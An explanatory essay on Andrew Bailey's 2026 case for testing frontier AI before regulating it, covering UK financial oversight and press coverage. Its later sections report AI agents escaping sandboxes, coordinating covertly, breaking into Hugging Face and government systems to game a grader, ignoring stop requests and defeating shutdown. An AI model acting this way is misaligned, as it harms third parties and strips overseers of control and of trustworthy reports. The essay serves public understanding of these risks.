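# The Bank of England governor's case for testing frontier AI before regulating it

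## The Bank of England and frontier AI: the background

Andrew Bailey is the governor of the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank. On 30 September 2026 he published an article about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. He recommended starting with rigorous testing of these models and said a formal regulatory framework might come later. Lyon (2026), in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*, described the article as a call for governments to do more testing before new models reach the public.

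Unusually for a central banker, Bailey has a view on how software companies should release their products. He has it because of the Bank's responsibilities beyond setting interest rates, and because of a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026.

### The Bank's other jobs

The Bank began in 1694 as the government's banker. It takes no deposits from the public, and most people hear of it only when it changes Bank Rate, the interest rate it pays commercial banks on the money they keep with it. Bank Rate affects interest rates on mortgages, loans and savings, and the Bank uses it to keep inflation close to the government's 2% target.

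The Bank of England issues banknotes, runs the core systems, such as CHAPS, that carry large transfers between banks and businesses, and supervises payment services such as Visa. It also regulates the country's major banks and insurers. It lends to other banks to steady the financial system, and when a bank fails, it tries to ensure that the bank leaves the market without harming everyone else.

The purpose of most of this is financial stability, meaning the financial system's ability to keep providing payments, credit and insurance under stress. The Bank of England, in *The financial system FAQs*, describes a stable system as one that provides crucial services "in good times and bad". Stability failed in the crisis of 2008, when several British banks came close to collapse. The government bailed them out because their closure would have cut customers off from their accounts and businesses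 from credit. The system can remain stable when share prices fall or a badly run bank closes, so long as people can still pay, borrow and insure.

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one place spreads and impairs the financial system as a whole. It can come from shared technology as well as from bad loans. In October 2025, an outage at a large cloud computing supplier affected numerous financial firms at once, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounted in *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Each firm had reasonably chosen to rent computing from a big, competent supplier. The danger was that so many had made the same choice, which is hard to see from inside any one firm.

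Individual firms also have little reason to look for systemic risk. Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024), in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, point out that firms typically take too little account of how their own failure would affect others. The Bank of England Act 1998 gives examples of systemic risk, including unsustainable growth in debt and the links between financial institutions. The list is open-ended, and Bennett and colleagues add operational disruption, including from cyber-attacks. AI comes into the Bank's remit mainly by this route, because a cyber-attack that stops a payment system threatens financial stability even if nobody has made a bad loan.

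### Who has power over the banks

After 2008 the government broke up the old regulator, the Financial Services Authority, and in 2013 two new ones replaced it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and major investment firms, more than 1,300 in all by the Bank's count. It checks whether each firm is safe and sound. It writes rules for these firms, requires them to hold enough capital to absorb losses, and tests how they would respond to hypothetical crises. It can intervene when a firm is run unsafely.

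The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a separate body, which regulates the conduct of around 35,500 firms. Its main question is how they treat their customers and whether markets work honestly. The FCA decides which firms may offer financial services in the first place, and its enforcement powers run as far as criminal prosecution. A large bank answers to both regulators. The PRA wants to know whether the bank could survive a recession, while the FCA would come after it for misleading people about a loan, to borrow the sort of contrast that the Bank of England draws in *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?*

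These two hold the direct legal power over banks. The Bank itself also oversees payment systems and clearing houses, which banks use to settle what they owe each other.

The governor chairs the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank committee responsible for identifying systemic risks and acting to reduce them. Six of its 13 members are Bank executives. The others are the head of the FCA, five external members and a Treasury representative who has no vote. The FPC does not supervise banks itself, so it acts through the PRA and the FCA.

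It can issue a Direction, which binds them. Parliament has allowed Directions only for capital requirements on lending to specific sectors, limits on how much banks borrow relative to their capital, and limits on mortgage lending. None of these powers covers software or AI companies.

The FPC can instead make a Recommendation about any aspect of what the PRA and FCA do, so long as it does not single out one firm. The two regulators must then comply or explain publicly why they will not. In June 2014, for example, the FPC sought to limit risky mortgages by recommending that lenders make no more than 15% of their new home loans at 4.5 times the borrower's income or above. The PRA turned this into rules and the FCA into guidance.

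The FPC can also send Recommendations to other bodies, though the law does not oblige them to reply. It did this in September 2022, when the market for UK government bonds stopped working properly. The committee recommended that the Bank step in, and that the Pensions Regulator make sure the funds many pension schemes relied on could withstand higher interest rates. It can also advise the Treasury to change which activities fall under financial regulation. Bennett and colleagues explain that it has this power because finance changes and risks move to areas the rules do not cover.

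HM Treasury, the finance ministry, is responsible for the financial system as a whole but does not supervise banks day to day. It sends the FPC a letter every year setting out the government's economic policy. It is also the department in charge of the sector's resilience, as Bailey (2026) noted in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, his July reply to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. MPs had asked him who led on AI and cyber risk in finance, and he answered that regulators, government and the national security authorities share the responsibility.

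Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system for the G20 group of large economies. The FSB has no legal power over banks or countries. It publishes standards and relies on its members to implement them at home, and in the summer of 2026 it was consulting on twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. Chairing the FSB gives Bailey a larger audience than a national central banker would normally have. On 31 August 2026, he wrote as chair to G20 finance ministers and central bankers, warning that the risks of frontier AI would cross national borders. Fitzgerald (2026) describes the two-page letter in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*.

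### Who watches the AI companies

None of these financial bodies supervises AI developers as such. The PRA can ask a bank how it uses an AI model, but it has no equivalent authority to ask Anthropic or OpenAI, as developers, what their next model can do.

The nearest thing to an exception is the regime for critical third parties, which are suppliers, such as cloud companies, whose failure could threaten UK financial stability. The Treasury decides which suppliers qualify, and in July 2026 it named the first four: the cloud and technology businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that serve the UK. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA have overseen them jointly since 13 July. The regulators can demand information from the four companies and write rules for them.

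The critical third parties regime gives financial regulators very little power over the AI industry, even though it covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop AI models. In *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the FCA said that designation differs from authorisation, and that oversight covers only the resilience of the services these companies provide to UK finance. In *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the UK government likewise excluded the companies' wider operations. Regulators may therefore press Google's cloud business on how fast it could recover from a failure that takes British banks offline, but the regime does not cover whether Google's newest model is good at hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list of designated companies.

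Two other public bodies look at frontier models or the hackers who might use them, though neither regulates banks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the models. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber-attacks, supplies the Bank with threat intelligence, technical expertise and national coordination. Both meet the banks in an industry group on resilience that the Bank chairs jointly with the trade association UK Finance. In May 2026 the group brought firms and authorities together to discuss frontier AI.

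Bailey seems at least partly comfortable with this division of labour. *Growth and regulation* (Bailey, 2026), his July speech to the City of London's annual dinner for financiers, raised two large questions about AI: who should get scarce electricity for data centres, and who is liable when an AI agent spends its owner's money badly. He said neither was for the Bank to answer. He treated cybersecurity differently, because cyber threats are also threats to financial stability. He wanted public authorities to coordinate the testing of frontier models for these threats, and he named AISI and the NCSC as the UK's strengths. The Bank would have an interest in the testing, but experts from other organisations would do the work on the models.

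### Frontier models and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it stops being one when better models arrive. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was clearly a frontier model in the spring of 2026.

Frontier models are general-purpose as well as capable, so a developer can end up with a model that can hack without setting out to build a hacking tool. Bailey explains in his letter to MPs that a model that can reason, write code, use other software, recover from its mistakes and keep going through a long task has most of what it needs to find a flaw in a program and exploit it. A programmer uses the same skills to find and fix the flaw. This is why the FPC could describe frontier AI as both a help to cyber defence and a danger to financial stability in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting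 on 26 June 2026* (2026).

Most frontier developers keep their models on computers they control and let customers use them over the internet. The developer can then choose its customers, watch for misuse and withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, so that others can run and alter it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025. Once thousands of people hold copies, nobody can recall them, and a user with some skill can train away the model's refusals.

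Open-weight models are a problem for any plan that depends on restricting access. Bailey told MPs that these models have far weaker safeguards. He also said that, on the expert evidence, it was only a matter of time before advanced hacking ability spread, including through them, but he did not say how long that would take.

### April 2026

The Bank was already working on AI before Mythos, but its concern was what happens when financial firms use AI themselves. In a January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in financial services. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, disputed this in a letter that MPs published on 16 April. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), Breeden described simulations of "herding", in which many traders make the same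 move at once, and joint work with other countries on how AI agents might affect trading.

Mythos raised the question of how outsiders might use it against those firms. Anthropic announced the model in early April but declined to release it to the public because it feared hostile actors would use it for hacking. It instead gave access to selected technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and to some governments, as the newspaper City AM reported in *Bank of England*. Organisations with early access could look for and repair software weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. By 22 May Anthropic had counted 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, the freely available code on which many commercial systems depend. These were possible flaws that the model had flagged and somebody still had to check.

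British officials had evidence of the model's strength beyond the company's own claims. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said within days that AISI had found Mythos to be the most capable model it had ever tested. Bailey later said the Bank began concentrating on frontier AI and cyber risk when the model was released.

Bailey first reacted publicly to Mythos on 14 April, at an event at Columbia University in New York. The war in Iran had been disrupting energy markets for weeks. Bailey said it would be reasonable to regard events in the Gulf as the latest challenge, but that news of another had come a few days earlier, that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". City AM took him to mean that the model threatened the world economy as much as the war did. Bailey presented Mythos as the more recent challenge but did not compare the severity of the two, and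 he hedged his claim about Anthropic with "may".

Bailey also acknowledged how little anyone knew about Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports that he urged central banks and financial regulators to work out quickly what the model meant for them. He told the audience that cyber risk "never goes away" and that the best public servants could do was to keep mitigating it. He wanted to know how far Mythos could find weaknesses in other people's systems that an attacker could use.

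## What the governor argued on 30 September 2026

On 30 September, five months after his remarks in New York, Bailey published an article on the Bank's website, "Frontier AI and the question of governance", setting out what he thought public authorities should do about models like Mythos. The Bank cannot make rules for AI developers, so he was trying to persuade people who can.

Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, quoted the article at length, and Lyon quoted a further passage about testing. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

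1. The most advanced AI models are improving themselves, in a process that resembles a closed loop if people have no effective means of intervening.
2. A powerful enough system in such a loop may leave society less able to oversee it and to intervene.
3. Frontier AI also increases the cyber threats facing the financial system.
4. Central banks are responsible for the stability of that system as a whole, so they cannot stand aside.
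5. Testing models before and after deployment shows whether people can intervene and whether intervening works.

Bailey concluded that rigorous testing is a sensible place to start, and that a more formal regulatory framework may follow.

Bailey worried that people could lose control of AI systems and that attackers could use AI against banks. One can happen without the other, since a hacker could do a great deal of damage with a model that doesn't improve itself at all. He proposed to begin with testing in both cases.

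### Self-improvement and control

According to Ingham, Bailey wrote that the most advanced forms of AI were improving themselves through "recursive learning". The more usual term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. For example, a company's engineers might use a model that writes good code to write and run the experiments that go into the next model. The new model is better at this work, so the engineers hand over more of it. Researchers usually mean this sequence of models rather than a single running model that rewrites itself, though Bailey's wording fits either.

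Bailey feared that this could become a "closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". Engineers call a control system closed-loop when it responds to measurements of its own results. A thermostat, for example, measures the room's temperature and turns the heating on or off automatically. A person still chooses the target temperature and can change it, whereas Bailey was worried about a loop that nobody could adjust.

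Bailey wrote that the process "resembles" a closed loop, and only where effective means of intervention are missing. He did not claim that models already govern themselves. He was less cautious about self-improvement, which, according to Ingham, he described as happening now. That factual claim needs its own evidence.

Bailey is concerned about how the loop affects everyone outside it. He wrote that a sufficiently powerful system "risks reducing the ability of society to exercise meaningful oversight and intervention". Oversight means knowing what the system is doing, and intervention means being able to change or stop it. Bank supervisors need both. They need the power to act when a bank is running out of money, but without figures that show the problem they will probably act too late. When AI helps to build AI, the work might become too fast or too complicated for people to follow, or they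 might be able to follow it but not stop it.

Bailey added that the question is urgent because it becomes more important as systems become more capable. A spam filter that retrains itself every night is a kind of closed loop, but its capabilities are limited.

He also wrote about "society", which includes far more people than the developers. On that wording, a company's firm control of its own model would not be enough if nobody outside the company could check or stop the model.

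### Why a central bank is involved

None of this is specific to finance. Bailey connects it to the sector with his claim, quoted by Ingham, that these models add materially to the "scale and sophistication" of the cyber threats to finance. Scale is roughly the number of attacks, and sophistication is how hard each one is to stop. A bank that can fend off ten clumsy attacks a day might still fail against a thousand of them, or against a single very sophisticated one.

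Bailey concluded that nobody can now consider the resilience of the financial system separately from advances in AI. He named payment networks, banks and "financial market infrastructures", the clearing houses and settlement systems that connect financial firms. Officials responsible for keeping these running therefore have to take an interest in what the next model can do, even if no bank buys it.

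His claim that central banks "cannot stand aside" also depends on what he thinks they are for. Four weeks earlier, in a speech at a London School of Economics conference, *The institutional form of independent central banks* (Bailey, 2026), he argued that they exist to protect public goods: stable money and a resilient financial system. Private firms tend to provide too little of a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they have paid for it. Someone who holds this view of central banks will find it hard to leave a threat to the whole system to the companies that build AI or to individual banks.

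Bailey argued that standing aside would mean assuming that technological progress will settle these questions on its own. He wanted authorities to engage with them "now, before the risks become more difficult to contain".

The governor called AI's potential benefits "immense" and thought it might contribute substantially to prosperity, so he was not asking anyone to give it up. He said the challenge was to make sure that society "retains the capacity to govern" AI systems as they become more capable.

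### Testing as the starting point

Bailey argued that "a sensible starting point is rigorous model testing", so that intervention would be "both possible and effective". An intervention can be possible without being effective. For example, a developer may be able to close the accounts of customers who use its model to break into hospitals, but the break-ins will not stop if those customers can open new accounts. Similarly, engineers may be able to halt a model in the middle of a task, but this achieves little if another copy carries on elsewhere.

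A test can only show whether an intervention would work. If it would not, somebody has to repair the safeguard or hold back the model. Bailey's argument also depends on this step, because testing would give society no more control if nobody acted on the results.

In the passage that Lyon quotes, Bailey called testing essential for understanding how increasingly complex systems behave and for identifying vulnerabilities. He also wanted it to "establish confidence in the safeguards that are intended to contain them". This last aim is the most demanding, because one successful attack can show that a safeguard is weak, but to show that it is strong, testers have to fail many times and persuade others that they tried hard enough. Lyon understood Bailey to want an agreed way for regulators and policymakers to do this testing and to intervene, which goes further than asking developers to check their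 own work.

Bailey wanted testing both before and after deployment, when people begin to use a model. Before deployment, the developer can still delay or change the model, and nobody outside depends on it yet. But testers cannot foresee everything that millions of users will try, or all the software they will connect to the model. Testing after deployment can catch some of what the earlier tests missed. The earlier tests matter more for an open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies.

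Ingham reports Bailey's view that a more formal regulatory framework may emerge over time but is not the right starting point. This is a claim about order. Bailey said only that a framework "may" emerge, so he neither promised one nor rejected one. The phrase "starting point" also leaves open whether developers must submit their models for testing or may decline. A law requiring them to submit would already be a kind of regulation, which complicates the order he proposed.

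### What the headlines changed

Two of the headlines that day went further than Bailey had. One was The National's, on a report by Harding (2026), *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*. Anyone who read only the headline would think that Bailey had ranked testing above regulation, and perhaps that he had offered it as a substitute. He had argued only that testing should happen earlier than regulation.

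The word "trumps" in the headline adds the idea that testing and regulation compete. The headline also omits Bailey's point that a formal framework might come later, which is the best evidence that he was talking about which should come first.

The line beneath the headline is closer to his argument because it describes a sequence: powerful AI systems "must be understood and controlled before regulation is addressed". But Bailey wanted authorities to begin with testing, whereas The National's wording would have them wait until the systems were under control before even considering regulation, and gaining that control could take a very long time.

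The trade publication Central Banking exaggerated in a different way in its report, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). "Ahead of regulation" gets the order right, but Bailey's word was "intervention", not "kill switch". A kill switch shuts a model down at once, which is only one way to intervene. A developer can also delay a release, remove a dangerous ability or restrict who may use the model. The headline mentions only the most dramatic of these options and omits testing, which is what Bailey had recommended. A tester might check whether a kill switch works, but installing one is a separate task.

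"Kill switch" also had another meaning at the Bank. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor, had raised the idea at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank was exploring switches that could halt trading if AI models went astray. Such a switch would stop activity in a financial market, but other users could still use the model itself.

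City AM's headline, that Bailey was calling for greater AI testing, was fair, although it left out regulation and therefore his case for testing first. Other parts of the page were less accurate. The opening sentence mentions testing before launch but not after it. The caption under Bailey's photograph refers to concerns that AI "was now controlling itself", which omits his condition about effective means of intervention and presents his warning as a description of something already happening.

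These differences matter because people often argue about AI regulation as a choice between more and less, and the word "trumps" puts Bailey on the side that wants less. Eleven weeks earlier, he had told an audience of financiers that this was a poor way to argue about regulation.

### How Bailey reached this position

In the autumn of 2025, Bailey talked about AI mainly as a tool for banks and their regulators. At a London School of Economics discussion that September, he said regulators should use it to spot problems in the firms they supervise, because they collect vast amounts of data and none of them could honestly claim to make the best use of it (Insurance Journal, 2025). He feared that a scandal would break and the authorities would discover they had held the evidence all along.

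*Regulating AI in financial services needs shift in standards, BOE's Bailey says* (Hersey and Gerace, 2025) reports Bailey's view that regulators could not hold generative AI in finance to the "old standards", because the technology keeps changing. Two weeks later he called for a "pragmatic and open-minded" approach to AI regulation. The phrase comes from an enthusiastic syndicated article, TokenRing's *Bank of England Governor urges pragmatic and open-minded AI regulation* (2025), which presented it as encouragement for innovation and for using AI to detect financial risks. The article is weak evidence for anything more precise. Bailey's doubt about the old standards may help explain why, a year later, he did not want to begin with a rulebook.

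All of this concerned AI used within finance. After Mythos, Bailey also had to consider models that no bank had chosen to use, and he had a proposal by July.

Bailey made this argument at the Mansion House on 14 July, in the speech that also raised the questions about electricity and AI agents. Most of the speech was about regulation in general. He argued that regulation should always have a "positive purpose". Officials should first say what they want to achieve, then design rules that will achieve it quickly and effectively, with as few undesirable side effects as possible. He thought too much of the debate was about whether there was too much regulation or too little, with no mention of what it was for.

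The governor's first example was bank capital. Regulators could protect deposits completely by forcing banks to hold only risk-free assets, but banks would then be unable to lend to ordinary businesses, which always involves some risk. Regulators therefore need banks to hold enough capital to absorb losses while they keep lending, and nobody can work out how much is enough just from a preference for more or less regulation. He gave a similar example from payments. People need to know that a pound in one account is worth the same as a pound in another, and that a completed payment won't be reversed. The Bank had based its proposed rules for stablecoins, a kind of digital money designed to hold a steady value, on those two aims.

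He then applied the method to AI, where he had a reason to be careful about side effects. By his figures, the rate at which the UK economy can grow without overheating had fallen from about 2.8% a year before the financial crisis to 1.3% since. Weaker productivity growth more than accounted for the fall, since the contribution from labour supply had risen. Bailey thought AI was the most likely successor to the steam engine, electricity and the internet as a technology that raises growth across the whole economy. He wanted regulation to aim at the "safe, productive use of AI" and expected the large questions that AI raises to need "probably a mixture of law and regulation", which is hard to reconcile with "testing trumps regulation" as a summary of his view.

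Bailey was more specific about frontier models. He called for much stronger coordination of testing before models go into wide circulation, beginning with public authorities. He argued that this had to be international because computer systems cross borders and no country can seal itself off. New models would then be tested across critical national infrastructure, meaning systems a country cannot do without, such as power and payments. He did not explain how this would work, but presumably the organisations that run these systems would use a new model to look for holes in their own defences before attackers had it.

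He also wanted organisations to be able to recover when defences fail. He mentioned "bare metal" recovery, which means rebuilding a computer system from scratch. Testing a model cannot give organisations that ability, so even in July he was asking for more than testing.

At the Mansion House, after describing both testing and recovery, Bailey said that on issues like these the best sort of regulation involves "working together to facilitate an agreed positive outcome". He was using "regulation" broadly enough to include cooperation on testing. In September he contrasted testing with a "more formal" framework, and the word "more" suggests that he may still have regarded testing as an informal kind of regulation. If so, the headline in The National contrasts testing with regulation more sharply than Bailey did.

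Bailey repeated the proposal nine days later on the letters page of the Daily Mail. The newspaper had published an article by Connor Axiotes, who argued that humanity had lost control of AI and described the Bank's cyber defences as unsophisticated. In his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026), Bailey agreed that frontier AI was a serious matter but called the claim about the Bank "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". He asked for international coordination on testing models before wider deployment.

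At the end of August he wrote to the G20 as chair of the FSB. His letter covered several dangers besides AI, including fragile government bond markets and investors who borrow to buy shares. He wrote that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. According to SiliconANGLE, he also saw significant opportunities for cyber defence, provided that resilience and preparedness kept up with the models.

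Bailey's request to governments was broader than in July. The press release, the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), describes it as a request to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment as a priority" and does not mention testing. The board's summary, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), adds that this should happen "on a global basis". A government could support safe release through testing, licences, compulsory delays or limits on who may use a model. Bailey was writing to countries at very different stages of regulating AI. Many still lack rules for deploying advanced models, according to the subheading of Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

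Bailey had already covered most of the 30 September article by the end of the summer: the cyber threat, testing before release and the need for public authorities to act. The main addition was the closed loop. At the Mansion House he had said that AI agents learn from their own experience and can pick up bad habits, such as lying or covering up gaps in their knowledge, but he raised this as a problem of legal liability. His case for testing there depended on cyber risk. In September he gave a second reason for testing, that society might lose the ability to govern AI systems. He also stated the order more plainly, with testing first and a formal framework possibly later.

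Bailey discussed AI again on 9 November in a lecture at the University of Zurich, though it was not his main subject. The host, SIAF, had announced a talk about central banks and the pressures on them (*Central Bank Independence in Today's World*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reports that he said frontier AI had increased the risk of cyber-attacks, but the coverage was mostly about money. Investment Week's *BoE's Bailey* (2026) led with his view that AI was already starting to benefit the UK economy. He named business services as one area where investment in AI was supporting activity, but did not estimate by how much.

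He also warned that this investment could threaten financial stability. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the danger arises if markets have overvalued the returns, if profits arrive late or if public trust weakens. The risk of losing public trust may give a central bank another reason to care about how well AI is governed. If people turn against the technology after a bad accident, investors counting on its growth could lose a great deal of money, even if the accident didn't directly affect a bank.

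Lyon had described the September article as the first in a series of letters on AI, but no second letter appears to have followed by early December.

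## Are models escaping human oversight?

Bailey begins his argument by claiming that the most advanced models are improving themselves in something like a closed loop, and that society may struggle to oversee a powerful system in such a loop. How worrying this is depends on what the loop contains, because people use "closed loop" for at least three arrangements that differ greatly in how much they leave for people to decide.

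### Three kinds of closed loop

The most ordinary kind is a model learning from its own outputs during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. All the leading developers do this. People choose the tasks and the grader, but they can read only a tiny fraction of the attempts, so a model may learn things that nobody meant to teach it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which models searched more and more often for hidden files and for the code that would grade them, and the training then reinforced the habit.

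Recursive self-improvement usually means a larger loop, in which AI helps a laboratory build better AI. This loop partly exists at the end of 2026. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

The share of code is only a rough guide, because a thousand routine lines may matter less than one decision about what to train a model on. A research task gives a better idea of the scale. After Claude models got into outsiders' computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had done, for other cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, a person would need more than 70 years of full-time work to review them. Anthropic's staff still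 decided to search, chose what to look for and dealt with what the search found.

In the last kind of loop, a system sets its own goals and limits without any human decision. Bailey's phrase about a model that "progressively governs itself" fits this kind best, but no such system exists. It would need to secure its own computing power, choose its own training and prevent people from changing it. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a similar distinction from the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who separates an AI that misbehaves from a "rogue" one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

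Bailey was therefore right that AI is helping to improve AI. But that is much further from AI governing itself than his article makes it seem, and the incidents of 2026 are the best evidence of how close models have come to doing so.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

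The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, according to its August technical report. An internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, also took part. The models worked as agents, meaning they acted through software tools instead of only writing answers. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without the internet.

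The trouble had started in training in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal file service and some agents reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed part of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity took the service down, but the people who dealt with the outage did not understand what the notes meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face on a large scale and took a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network.

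METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not investigate until 19 July, when it received an internal alert, and it traced the break-in to its agents a day later. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

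OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to cheating, with agents looking online for solutions to tasks in ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make the answers look honestly obtained. OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were trying to beat, so the break-in, by hundreds of agents, did not raise their scores.

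OpenAI quarantined the research model and stopped some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when the pause became public. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists it as the last in a series of signs that the company had missed or not acted on.

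### Australia and the September pause

While reviewing old training runs in mid-August, OpenAI found that its models had also entered Australian government websites in June. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the most serious case. Someone had asked an internal test model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model could not find the figure, so it broke into a Medicare statistics service, took internal files and login details, and left its own files behind. The other sites belonged to two health data bodies and a crime statistics office. OpenAI said its models had taken no records about individual patients or crimes.

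OpenAI told the first two agencies on 10 September and the last on 24 September. By then Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, had already announced the Medicare breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it had responded. It promised a taskforce of outside local experts to propose better rules for reporting such cases.

Meanwhile, on 20 September, another model, an agent practising web searches in an offline environment, found a way round the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot at least 20 questions, including what the capital of France is. According to 观察者网's *入侵美澳政府网站！OpenAI暂停最先进模型训练* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on American coverage, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff were looking at it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and it took two and a half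 hours for someone to end the run by hand.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) connects the pause to that failed shutdown. The public learned of the pause several days after it began. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on American government websites over the summer. In most cases the agents had read public data, but one took information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere online.

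On 28 September OpenAI also postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Bailey's article came out two days later, while the training pause was still in force. A reader of that week's news could easily have concluded that AI companies were losing control of their models.

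### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic found similar problems after OpenAI's July disclosure prompted it to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.

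In these cases, unlike the one at Hugging Face, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the people who set up the tests had connected it to the real internet by mistake. A model has not defied anyone if it attacks a real company that it has good reason to think is imaginary. The wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out on 9 October, too late to influence Bailey's article, and covers less serious behaviour. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that the owner had restricted, and got round limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local governments. Anthropic said the effects were minimal.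 It informed the agencies and the White House, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Most of these actions were attempts to finish a task. That is some comfort, since harm was not the aim, but it also means that an ordinary request can lead to a break-in. The question about skin medicines, for example, was one a junior civil servant might routinely look up.

### Failures of containment and judgement

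Containment means keeping a model within the computers, networks and permissions that its developer has chosen. It failed in every serious case, sometimes because a model found a flaw and sometimes because a person had left a connection open. The models also showed poor judgement, working around obstacles when they should have stopped or asked.

The models' instructions seem to deserve only part of the blame. OpenAI asked the models to attack software and gave them tasks that may have had no solution. But one agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, then carried on because of the goal. A second agent held back until a third posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the second took as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and the instructions alone can't easily explain why agents under the same rules acted so differently.

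The agents that formed a group came closer to self-government than any others in these incidents. For some days they operated outside their limits. They divided up the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to collect access and information for the group, which no person had asked them to do. But they coordinated badly, getting in one another's way and ignoring requests to stop. More importantly, they were not improving themselves. They were being evaluated, and an evaluation measures a model without changing it, so their discoveries could not make the next model better unless OpenAI trained on them.

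The Australian case is more awkward because the models entered those sites in June during training as well as evaluation. In training, a break-in that produces the right answer may earn a reward, which would make the model more likely to break in again. This would be a failure of the ordinary training process and would not require any ambition on the model's part.

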